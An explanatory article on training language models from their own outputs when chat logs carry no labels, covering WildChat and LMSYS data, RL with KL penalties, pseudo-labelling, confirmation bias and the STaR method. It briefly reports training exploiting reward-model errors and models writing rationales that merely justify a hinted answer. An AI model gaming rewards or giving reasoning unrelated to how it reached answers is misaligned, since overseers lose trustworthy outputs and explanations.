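# Training language models on their own outputs when conversations carry no labels

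## What an unlabelled conversation does and does not tell a trainer

A large language model continues text by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picking one, adding it to the text, and repeating. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. They then post-train it to be an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Post-training has mostly relied on labels, which are information from outside the model about what the right output is, such as a correct answer, a grade, or a person's preference for one reply over another.

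Ordinary conversations with chatbots seldom come with labels, so researchers have looked for ways to train on them using labels that the model itself supplies. In this approach, called self-training, a model learns from outputs or judgements that it or an earlier version of it produced. How well self-training can work depends on what an ordinary conversation contains.

In an invented conversation, a user asks a chatbot for a Python function that sorts a list of numbers. The chatbot returns a dozen lines of code. The user replies that the function crashes on an empty list. The chatbot returns a corrected version, and the user closes the window.

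Nobody graded either version of the code or wrote a correct function to compare them with. The user never compared the two versions or confirmed that the fix worked, so the conversation doesn't show that the user preferred the corrected one. The correction may have fixed the crash and broken something else.

The trainer has the request, the code, the complaint and the user's departure. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) represents one interaction as a triple (x, y, o), where x is the conversation so far, y is the model's response and o is the user's next message. For the first version of the sorting function, o is the complaint, but the corrected version has no o because the user left without replying. The complaint is good evidence because it names an input that anyone could run, but it doesn't show whether the function sorts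 other inputs correctly. The departure is much weaker evidence. The user may have left because the code worked, may have given up, or may have pasted a broken function into a larger program without noticing.

### Where such conversations come from

Two public logs let researchers study conversations like this in bulk. To build one of them, *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots online, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and asked users for permission to publish the transcripts in return. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they gathered 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, in 68 languages. About 41% go beyond a single exchange. In a sample of 1,000 opening requests in English, help with writing made up 61.9%, coding 6.7% and mathematical reasoning 6.1%. Most of what people ask for has no test, so the sorting conversation is unusual in that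 a programmer can test the function. A later release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, leaves out everything from September 2024 on because of huge spikes in traffic that was mostly not conversation.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released the other log, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, which contains one million conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023. Nearly half are with a single open model, Vicuna-13B. Many visitors had come to the website to compare chatbots, but the release does not include which answers they preferred. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, describe the LMSYS conversations as shorter, with more edge cases, because people were testing the models, and WildChat as closer to daily work. Given these differences, a method that succeeds on one log may well fail on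 the other.

WildChat also suggests that a trainer can infer little from a user's departure. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify 100,000 English WildChat conversations. The model marked 62,557 as failures of some kind, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The most frequent pattern was the "walkaway", an abrupt and unexplained exit. The 79% is high partly because 63% of the conversations have only one user message, and a user who never writes again cannot complain. Among failures in longer conversations, the share with no overt sign falls to 50%. A second model, GPT-5.4, agreed with 94% of Claude's verdicts in a sample of 10,000, which is better evidence that the verdicts are consistent than that they are correct. Still, if the figures are even roughly right, a trainer who counted silence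 as approval would reward many bad answers.

Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. Far fewer answers failed. Most of the failures were still invisible, but that was almost inevitable because no user was present to react to the new answers.

Companies hold far larger logs than these, and their own terms allow them to train on much of the material. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, but excludes business accounts and developers' traffic by default, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic trains on consumer chats and coding sessions if the user allows it, according to *Is my data used for model training?* It introduced that choice in August 2025 and keeps the data of those who agree for five years. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reports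 that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down can release the entire conversation for training, at OpenAI even after the user has opted out. A thumbs-down is a grade, and therefore a label. The user with the sorting function pressed neither button, and neither company explains in these documents how it uses ungraded conversations in training.

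Developers can pay people to label conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. The OpenAI contractors summarise what the user seems to have wanted, then rate and critique several generated responses, so they have to guess the user's intention before they grade anything. They can read only a small fraction of what users write, because ChatGPT has more than 900 million users.

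### How a label changes a model

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, usually on much less data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides current post-training into three methods: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, tuning to human preferences, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

All of them act on the policy, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses. The notation is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: the probability that the model, with its internal numbers set to $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Supervised fine-tuning needs a target response $y^*$ for each prompt, and training lowers this quantity:

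$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

The loss is the negative sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each token of the target, based on the prompt and the preceding tokens. Lowering it makes the model more likely to write the target. The trainer wants this when the target is an expert's sorting function, but if the target is the logged code, which crashes on empty lists, the model becomes more likely to write code that crashes in the same way.

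Reinforcement learning needs no target, only a reward $r(x, y)$, a number that scores whatever the model wrote. Because the policy is a distribution, the same prompt can produce different answers, and the trainer samples several. Suppose the model writes four sorting functions, a program tests each one, and two pass. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. One common recipe, used by Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compares each of the $k$ responses with the average of the others:

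$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

A passing function scores 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and a failing one scores 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. Training then makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. When all four pass or all four fail, every score is zero, so the reward provides no training signal for that prompt.

In coding and mathematics the reward can come from tests or known answers. Elsewhere it usually comes from human ratings, from another model's ratings, or from a reward model, a second network that developers train to predict which response people would prefer. Such a network makes mistakes, and if nothing holds the policy back, training will find responses that exploit them, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. The usual restraint is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, or reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.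 It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This is the average, over responses from the current policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response is now than it was at the start. It is zero when the two models agree. A response that has gone from a probability of 5% to 50% contributes log 10, about 2.3, in half of all draws. Training then maximises the average reward minus the penalty:

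$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

The starting model's probability for each response is multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the factor for a reward of 1 is about 7 times the factor for a reward of 0. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it is about 22,000 times as large. A response that starts with zero probability stays at zero, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, adds that the starting probability of a long response can be astronomically small without being zero. The starting model therefore limits what training can reach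 in practice.

Practitioners disagree about how strong the penalty should be. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) says that the penalty prevents incoherent output but also limits improvement. Mittal and colleagues list several recent training recipes that set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the penalty. With or without it, the calculation is the same whether the reward comes from a test, a paid reader or the model's own rating of its output. This makes self-training possible, but it also means the procedure cannot detect a false reward.

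### Four settings that are easy to confuse

Suppose a trainer has 10,000 coding requests. If every request comes with a label, such as an expert's solution or a set of tests, the training is supervised. If only 200 have labels, it is semi-supervised, and the trainer typically uses the other 9,800 by letting the model guess their labels. If none have labels, it is unsupervised, and the trainer has only the requests and what the model produces from them.

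In distillation, the trainer sends the requests to a stronger model and trains the weaker one on the answers. The information comes from outside the model in training, although distillation can look unsupervised because no person has labelled anything.

A model trained on unlabelled conversations may be imitating a stronger model that wrote the answers, which is easy to overlook. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on raw WildChat conversations. It scored 6.35 out of 10 on MT-bench, a test of chat ability that GPT-4 grades, against 6.26 for Meta's own chat version. The logs contained no labels, but GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 had written every answer, so the small model was imitating much stronger ones. Zheng and colleagues compared stronger and weaker sources more directly, using LMSYS conversations. Llama-2 7B scored 6.03 after training on 45,000 conversations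 with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and 5.86 after training on 39,000 conversations with open models, which the researchers had selected by users' votes. They attributed the gap to the quality of the answers, though the open-model set also held little more than half as much text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the stronger model's role by calling their own set-up distillation, since a stronger model rewrites the answers that users complained about.

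The term "self-improvement" can refer to more than one training setting. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines it as repeated improvement without continuous human supervision, and expressly allows teacher models and automatic checkers. By that definition, a model that learns from a stronger teacher and a model that learns from its own guesses can both count. "Unsupervised" describes one training step rather than the model's whole history, and a chatbot that now trains on its own answers was usually trained earlier with a great deal of human labelling.

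### Three degrees of missing information

Where labels are scarce, it matters a good deal how much is missing.

In the mildest case, the trainer knows the answer but not the reasoning that leads to it. A mathematics problem with an answer key but no worked solution is an example, and a request for sorting code with a good set of tests is nearly the same. The model has to supply the steps, and the trainer can discard attempts that reach the wrong answer, but this won't remove bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one.

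In an unlabelled conversation, the trainer has only the user's next message to learn from. The complaint about the empty list is evidence about the answer, but someone or something has to interpret it, and often the user sends no further message. Kleine Buening and colleagues started with about 20,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a curated subset of WildChat, and found that around 6,000 ended after a single response. The other 14,000 gave them about 50,000 triples.

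In the most extreme case, the trainer has only the prompt. Any reward must then come from the model itself, based on how often its sampled answers agree, how confident it is in them, or how it rates them when prompted. The corrected sorting function is an example, because the user left without replying.

As that example shows, one conversation can contain more than one degree of missing information. A trainer can also change the degree by doing extra work. For example, the trainer could spend an hour writing tests for the sorting function, which would grade both versions of the code without relying on the user's patience or the model's own assessment.

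## Pseudo-labels and self-training

Researchers trained models on the models' own guesses long before chatbots existed. Most of that work was on classification, where the output is one of a few fixed classes. This simpler setting makes it easier to see how self-training works and how it goes wrong.

Suppose a trainer wants a classifier that sorts users' follow-up messages into complaints and everything else. People have labelled 200 messages, and another 1,000 have no labels. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, a survey of the field, describe a loop that would run as follows:

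1. Train a classifier on the 200 labelled messages.
2. Run it on the unlabelled messages, so that each one gets a probability for each class.
3. Wherever the higher probability reaches a threshold, say 0.9, treat the predicted class as if it were a true label, and move the message into the training set.
4. Train a new classifier on the larger set and return to step 2. Stop when no unlabelled messages remain or none reaches the threshold.

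The label that the classifier supplies in step 3 is a pseudo-label. With $p_\theta(c \mid x)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$, and $\tau$ for the threshold, the rule is:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \, p_\theta(c \mid x) \quad \text{if} \quad \max_c \, p_\theta(c \mid x) \geq \tau$$

The trainer has to hold some messages back in each round. Amini and colleagues note that if the classifier labelled all 1,000 at once, the retrained classifier would only copy the first one, and so would perform just like it.

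Using a threshold assumes that the classifier makes most of its mistakes where it is unsure. A low threshold lets in more wrong labels, while a high one relies more on the classifier's confidence, which can be high for bad reasons when it has seen only 200 labelled examples. For this reason, *Improve Event Extraction via Self-Training with Gradient Guidance* (2022) takes the confidence score from a second model instead of using the model's own probabilities. *Self-training Strategies for Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes another option, which is to keep predictions with low entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the classes. With only two classes, this ranks the messages in the same order as the probability of the predicted class does.

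### Early versions and the link to entropy

Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown, recurring pattern. The machine converges to the best possible detector when a teacher corrects it. It doesn't when it learns from its own output instead, though Scudder calculated that it would do almost as well in any practical case.

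Thirty years later, Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, used the loop to separate the senses of ambiguous words such as "plant", which can mean a living thing or a factory. Yarowsky collected 7,538 uses of "plant" and chose two seed words, "life" and "manufacturing". The program marked the 82 uses that appeared with "life" as living plants and the 106 that appeared with "manufacturing" as factories. It learned further clues from these marked uses (a nearby "animal" suggests a living plant, a nearby "employee" a factory), marked the uses it was now confident about, and repeated the process. Averaged over 12 words, its accuracy was 95.5%, against 96.1% for a program that learned from hand-labelled text. Accuracy rose to 96.5% when Yarowsky added the rule that a word seldom changes sense within a document, but the supervised program did not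 use this rule. Despite the word "unsupervised" in the title, the method relied on outside information in the form of seed words, and a person had picked the best ones.

Yarowsky's program could also correct its mistakes, because a use of a word kept its label only while the program's confidence stayed above the threshold. Some strong clues could still become "entrenched" for the wrong sense, and Yarowsky tried to dislodge them by widening the window of surrounding words and randomly varying the threshold.

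*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) applied a simpler version, without a threshold, to neural networks. At every update, each unlabelled example gets the class to which the network currently assigns the highest probability. To limit the harm from bad early guesses, the pseudo-labels start with zero weight, which then rises slowly. On handwritten digits, this cut the error rate from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100 labels, and from 3.72% to 2.80% with 3,000 labels.

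Lee argued that training on pseudo-labels is in effect entropy minimisation, a method that Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, had proposed earlier. Their classifier maximises:

$$\sum_{\text{labelled}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) \; - \; \lambda \sum_{\text{unlabelled}} H\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_j)\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

The first sum rewards the classifier for giving high probability to the true labels. The second penalises uncertain predictions on the unlabelled examples, as measured by their entropy. With two classes, a 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.67 and a 99–1 split has 0.06. Training on a pseudo-label also tends to lower entropy, because it raises the probability of the class that was already most probable. Grandvalet and Bengio show that a form of self-training optimises the same quantity with $\lambda$ fixed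 at 1, whereas their method lets the trainer choose a smaller value and so rely less on the unlabelled data.

The second sum doesn't depend on the right answer, so a classifier that assigns 99% probability to the wrong class does as well on it as one that assigns 99% to the right class. In Lee's experiment with 600 labels, entropy on the unlabelled digits fell from 0.035 to 0.007, and the error rate fell from 8.57% to 5.03%. Whether certainty and accuracy rise together like this depends on the data.

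### The cluster assumption

Grandvalet and Bengio point out that unlabelled examples provide no information about classes unless the trainer assumes some connection between where examples lie and their class. Self-training relies on the cluster assumption that examples of one class lie close together and that sparse regions separate them from other classes.

When each cluster of examples contains only one class, a few labels can be enough to label many examples correctly. The first classifier is confident about examples close to the labelled ones. Once these have pseudo-labels, the next classifier becomes confident about examples a little further out, and the labels spread through the cluster until they reach a gap. The boundary between the classes settles in that gap, where there are few examples to misclassify. But if a cluster contains two classes, the same process can spread a label across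 the true boundary.

Grandvalet and Bengio built a case of this kind. They drew points from two separate clouds but placed the true boundary through the middle of both. A model that matched each cloud to a class got steadily worse as they added unlabelled points. Entropy minimisation did about as well as training on the labels alone, but only because they chose $\lambda$ by testing on held-out labelled points. The chosen value was close to zero, so the unlabelled points had little influence on training.

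Grandvalet and Bengio found a more natural case in 375 photographs of faces, with seven expressions to recognise. A method that spreads labels between similar photographs got 63.8% wrong, no better than copying the label of the nearest labelled photograph, which got 63.1% wrong. The collection held several pictures of each person, and they suggest that the methods were matching people instead of expressions. The photographs probably did form clusters, but ones that didn't correspond to the expressions.

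### A worked example

In a hypothetical first round, 600 of the 1,000 unlabelled messages reach the threshold of 0.9, and 30 of those 600 have the wrong pseudo-label, an error rate of 5%. The trainer cannot observe this rate because the true labels are missing. Amini and colleagues describe ways to put an upper limit on it for some classifiers, but the limit is tight only if most mistakes are among the less confident predictions.

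Suppose first that the 30 errors have nothing in common. Each wrongly labelled message then has many similar messages around it with correct labels. A classifier that learns general patterns rather than memorising individual messages will mostly follow the correct labels. The trainer has gained 570 correct examples along with 30 wrong ones, and the new classifier may well label most of those 30 correctly if the trainer runs it on them again.

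Now suppose that all 30 errors are polite complaints, such as "Thanks! It still crashes on an empty list, though." The first classifier has learned that thanks mean satisfaction. Of the 600 messages it kept, 40 are polite complaints, and it marked 30 of them as satisfied. The overall error rate is still 5%, but it is 75% among polite complaints. Retraining on these labels reinforces the mistake. In the second round, another 200 messages reach the threshold, including 50 more polite complaints, all with the wrong label. Even if the other 150 are correct, 80 of the 800 pseudo-labels are now wrong, and the error rate has doubled to 10%.

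Raising the threshold to 0.99 would not help if the classifier is most certain about messages that begin with thanks. The only evidence against the false rule is any polite complaints among the 200 labelled messages, and if there are five of them, they are outnumbered by the 80 examples that support the rule.

Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, observed something similar with real photographs. They applied a method built on pseudo-labels to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. The classifier already recognised cars well and kept improving on them, but it recognised dogs poorly. Its accuracy on dogs stayed low with 25 labelled pictures in every class, and fell when the researchers cut the labels to 12 each for half the classes, including dogs. Zhu and colleagues note that average accuracy almost always rises with such methods, so a trainer who checks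 only the average can miss the loss.

### Confirmation bias

When a classifier fits its own wrong pseudo-labels, it becomes more confident in them and harder to correct. Researchers call this confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) measured it and tested two remedies in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*.

The naive version trains a network briefly on the labelled pictures and then on all the pictures. The pseudo-labels are the network's predicted probabilities for all the classes, updated after each pass through the data. The network learned to fit these labels closely, including the wrong ones.

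The first remedy is mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$x = \delta x_p + (1-\delta)x_q, \qquad y = \delta y_p + (1-\delta)y_q$$

A picture blended from 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label of 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Training on these blends discourages extreme confidence, so the network fits its own predictions less closely.

The second remedy is to require a minimum number of labelled pictures in every batch, the small group of examples the network sees before each update. With 500 labels among some 50,000 pictures and batches of 100, a typical batch contains one labelled picture and 99 pseudo-labelled ones. Arazo and colleagues raised the minimum to 16 by reusing the same labelled pictures more often. They then measured the error rate on pictures held out from training. CIFAR-100 is a harder set with 100 classes.

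| Error rate (%) | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labels | 52.44 | 11.40 | 48.54 |
| With at least 16 labelled per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 | 46.60 |
| With mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 | 41.80 |
| With both | 13.68 | 6.90 | 38.78 |

With 500 labels, the naive version got more than half the pictures wrong. In a separate comparison, a network trained on the 500 labels alone had an error rate of 43.64%. The two figures come from different test pictures and slightly different set-ups, but they suggest that the naive version was worse than not using the unlabelled pictures at all. The two remedies together cut the error rate by almost three quarters. With 4,000 labels, an ordinary batch already contains about eight labelled pictures, and the minimum number per batch made little difference.

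How well these fixes work depends somewhat on the settings and the network. Raising the minimum to 64 pushed the error with 500 labels back up to 19.40%. A different network with both fixes still had an error of 29.50%. Adding random changes to the pictures' colours and switching off a random tenth of the network's units during training reduced that to 10.94%.

The same experiments show that too much pressure towards certainty can make a network much less accurate. The training objective included an entropy penalty like Grandvalet and Bengio's. Because a network can reach zero entropy by giving every picture the same label with complete confidence, the objective also included a second penalty that discourages putting everything in one class. When Arazo and colleagues kept the second penalty weak and made the entropy penalty 20 times stronger, the error with 500 labels rose from 22.94% to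 83.96%. Giving every picture the same label would produce an error of 90%. Language models have a comparable failure called training collapse, in which true accuracy falls while the self-generated reward keeps rising.

Confirmation bias grows unevenly as labels become scarcer. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) trained a small network on two interlocking crescents of points. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class, but much worse with 2. Briefly adding better pseudo-labels from a separate clustering method helped most at the very start of training, before the network had fitted its early mistakes. This suggests that a trainer with little outside information should use it early, though a toy problem is weak evidence about language models.

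### Self-training on pretrained language models

Most of these methods date from when researchers trained networks from scratch. A pretrained model has already learned a great deal from unlabelled text, so it was unclear what pseudo-labels would add. Du, Grave and colleagues (2021), in *Self-training Improves Pre-training for Natural Language Understanding*, reported gains of up to 2.6% over RoBERTa, a pretrained model for analysing text. They selected their unlabelled sentences by searching a bank of billions for ones that resembled the labelled examples.

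*Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models* (Shi et al., 2023) was less encouraging. It compared five self-training methods with continued pretraining, in which RoBERTa is first trained to fill in hidden words in the task's texts and then trained on the labelled examples. All the tasks involved classifying text, either reviews by sentiment or news stories and questions by topic.

Self-training clearly beat continued pretraining on one set of film reviews. With only 20 labels, the best self-training method scored 94.4, compared with 86.9 for continued pretraining and 83.3 for training on the labels alone. On a second set, of much shorter film reviews, four of the five self-training methods scored between 37 and 43 with 40 labels, far below the labels alone (74.7) and continued pretraining (82.6). On product reviews and question topics, continued pretraining beat every self-training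 method, usually by one or two points. Across the ten main comparisons, continued pretraining scored below the labels alone once, by 0.6 points.

With few unlabelled texts but a reasonable number of labels, self-training also did worse than training on the labels alone in 33% to 67% of cases, depending on the task, while continued pretraining never did. When the labelled examples were short film reviews and the unlabelled ones came from the other film-review set, one leading method's score dropped from 83.0 to 46.7. A trainer with labels from one chatbot's users and logs from another's could face the same problem.

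Continued pretraining has an advantage here because the hidden words are in the text, so the model always learns from a correct target. These results are dated, since RoBERTa is tiny by current standards and the tasks only required choosing a class. But a later study of image models points the same way. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning a small part of a pretrained model on a few labels often matched methods that also used the unlabelled images. Pseudo-labels did bring further gains when they combined the predictions of several different pretrained models, whose mistakes are less likely to coincide. *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (2025) also takes pseudo-labels from a large pretrained model, which is close to distillation if that model is not the one being trained.

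### When the output is free text

Nearly every part of the self-training loop works less well for a chatbot, because its replies don't come from a fixed set of classes. *Improving Cross-Lingual Reading Comprehension with Self-Training* (2021) covers a case between classification and open-ended conversation. Its model produces several answers to a question about a passage, each with a confidence score, and the highest-scoring answer becomes a pseudo-label if its score reaches the threshold. This is still close to classification, because the model selects from a short list.

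A fixed probability threshold doesn't work well for longer text. If a model writes a 200-token function and gives each token a probability of 0.95, the probability of the whole function is about 0.00004, far below a threshold of 0.9 even if the function is correct. The model also spreads its probability over replies that mean the same thing, such as sorting functions that differ only in their variable names. A low probability may therefore mean only that there are many ways to write the answer. Researchers who use confidence as a reward for language models first have to decide whether to measure it for the exact wording of a reply or for its meaning.

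A pseudo-label for a follow-up message is either correct or wrong, but a reply can be partly right. For example, a sorting function that crashes on an empty list may have eleven good lines and one missing check. Using it as a training target reinforces the error along with the good lines, while discarding it loses the good lines.

The cluster assumption is doubtful here as well. A broken function can differ from a correct one by a single line, and two correct functions can look nothing alike. Replies may therefore group by topic or style much more than by correctness, as the photographs seem to have grouped by person.

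Continued pretraining is also not as safe an alternative for a chatbot as it is for a classifier. A classifier can learn about language from unlabelled reviews without being told which class is correct. A chatbot's output is the text itself, so it would learn the mistakes in the logged replies as well.

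## Self-generated rationales checked against known answers

A free-text reply is hard to check as a whole, but it sometimes ends in an answer that a program can compare with an answer key, such as the number at the end of a mathematics solution. If the key gives only final answers, a trainer can have the model write the missing reasoning. Reasoning that a model writes before its final answer is usually called a rationale.

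Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a training method called the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) on this idea. STaR doesn't need labelled reasoning, but it does need the correct answer to every training question, so it cannot run on unlabelled conversations as they stand. Some later methods apply the same procedure to unlabelled data by replacing the correct answers with weaker evidence. Zelikman and colleagues suggested one such replacement, a majority vote among the model's own answers.

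### How STaR works

The trainer starts with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with answers, and about ten worked examples.

1. Put the worked examples in front of a training question. Each one shows a question, a rationale and an answer, so the model tends to continue in the same pattern. This is few-shot prompting.
2. Have the model write a rationale and an answer for every training question.
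3. Keep the rationale if its answer matches the key.
4. Where the answer is wrong, show the model the question again with the correct answer marked, and have it write a new rationale. Keep this one if it ends in the correct answer, but delete the mark from the stored question. This step is rationalization.
5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on all the rationales kept in this round.
6. Return to step 1 with the fine-tuned model. Stop when accuracy no longer rises.

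One of the worked examples asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and offers five options, including a grocery cart and a fruit market. The rationale given for choosing the cart is that the answer should be the place where groceries go before checkout. If the model had chosen the fruit market for a training question like this, in step 4 it would see the same question with "grocery cart" marked as correct and write a new rationale. The training set would then contain the question without the mark, followed by the new rationale, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

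In step 5, Zelikman and colleagues restart training from the original model to avoid overfitting, which is learning the training examples too closely to do well on new ones. *AdaSTaR* (2025) lists several later variants that keep training the latest model instead.

The model must get some questions right at the start, or there is nothing to train on. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start improving this way even on addition.

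### The link to reinforcement learning

STaR looks like supervised fine-tuning, but it also approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For questions $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, the expected total reward is:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{(r,\hat{y}) \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y} = y_i)\right]$$

Here $r$ is a rationale, $\hat{y}$ is the answer that follows it, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the answer is correct. The expectation is a sum over every rationale and answer that the model could write, each weighted by its probability. Only those probabilities depend on $\theta$. Since $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$, the gradient, which is the direction of change in $\theta$ that raises $J$ fastest, is:

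$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{(r,\hat{y}) \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y} = y_i)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(r, \hat{y} \mid x_i)\right]$$

The last factor is the change to the model's parameters that makes a piece of text more likely. Supervised fine-tuning makes the same change for its target text, so the formula amounts to fine-tuning on the model's own outputs, with a weight of 1 for those that end in the correct answer and 0 for the rest. Step 3 applies these weights by discarding the outputs that end in a wrong answer.

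STaR departs from the formula in two ways. It generates one rationale per question by picking the most probable token at each step, whereas the formula uses random samples. It also makes many updates on the same batch of rationales, even though the model that generated them changes after the first update.

STaR also weights responses differently from the recipe that compares each response with the others. When two of four sorting functions passed their tests, that recipe weighted the four functions 2/3, 2/3, −2/3 and −2/3. STaR's rule would weight them 1, 1, 0 and 0. The failed functions would be left out of training, so nothing would directly lower their probability.

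### Reasoning backwards from the answer

Without rationalization, the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions, because it learns nothing from the ones it fails. Zelikman and colleagues describe rationalization as a change in where the rationales come from. In step 2, the model samples from $p(r \mid x)$, the rationales it would write given only the question. In step 4, it samples from something closer to $p(r \mid x, y)$, the rationales that fit the question and the answer together. Bayes' rule connects the two:

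$$p(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

A rationale becomes more probable under $p(r \mid x, y)$ if it tends to lead to the correct answer $y$. If the model solves a question once in 200 attempts, a trainer sampling from $p(r \mid x)$ would need 200 attempts on average to find a rationale that works. Every rationale sampled from $p(r \mid x, y)$, paired with the answer $y$, would be one of the successful attempts.

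But marking the answer in the prompt doesn't make a model sample from this exact distribution. What the model writes after seeing the answer may be quite unlike its own successful attempts. For example, a rationale for a hard equation could begin by trying x = 7, which is a sensible first step only for a writer who already has the answer. Zelikman and colleagues say rationalization could count as an "off-policy" estimate of the gradient, meaning that the samples come from a different distribution than the one being trained. An exact estimate would correct for this by giving less weight to rationales the model would rarely write without the hint, but STaR gives every kept rationale the same weight. The model can therefore learn from problems it couldn't otherwise solve, but it may also learn steps that make no sense without the answer.

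Zelikman and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they left examples of hints in the training data, the model learned that the final answer always matches the hint. When asked where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France, the model wrote that an airport is a place where people wait for flights, but concluded that the answer was the train station, which was the marked option.

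In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort security alerts into malicious and benign. Its rationalizations often openly relied on the answer it had been given, with wording like "the answer is provided, and thus the correct answer is malicious". The researchers wrote a more detailed prompt and had a language model discard rationalizations that didn't read like independent analysis. This selects for rationales that look independent, but it doesn't show that the model could have reached the answer by that reasoning. *See, Think, Learn* (2025), which adapts STaR to questions about images, also warns that revealing the answer can produce rationales that are correct only on the surface.

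Even a rationale written without a hint may not describe how the model arrived at its answer. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on a related method, notes that nobody can know whether the reasoning a model expresses matches its internal processing.

### The experiments with GPT-J

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-J is tiny and weak by current standards, and the results are mainly of historical interest.

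The first task was adding two numbers of up to five digits. The rationale was a scratchpad showing the addition digit by digit from right to left, with each carry. With only worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round of STaR with rationalization raised that to 32%. After 16 rounds, overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without scratchpads. Rationalization also let the model learn several lengths at once, whereas without it the model generally had to master each length before making progress on the next. Rationalization is best justified on this task, because a scratchpad with a wrong digit usually produces a wrong sum.

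The second task was CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, such as the one about grapes. The third was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

| Accuracy (%) | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |

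On CommonsenseQA, STaR almost matched GPT-3, a model 30 times larger, which scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers only. Zelikman and colleagues found that part of STaR's gain came from including the worked examples in the fine-tuning text. When they left the examples out, STaR scored 69.9% with rationalization and 60.9% without it, which was hardly better than training the same model on answers alone.

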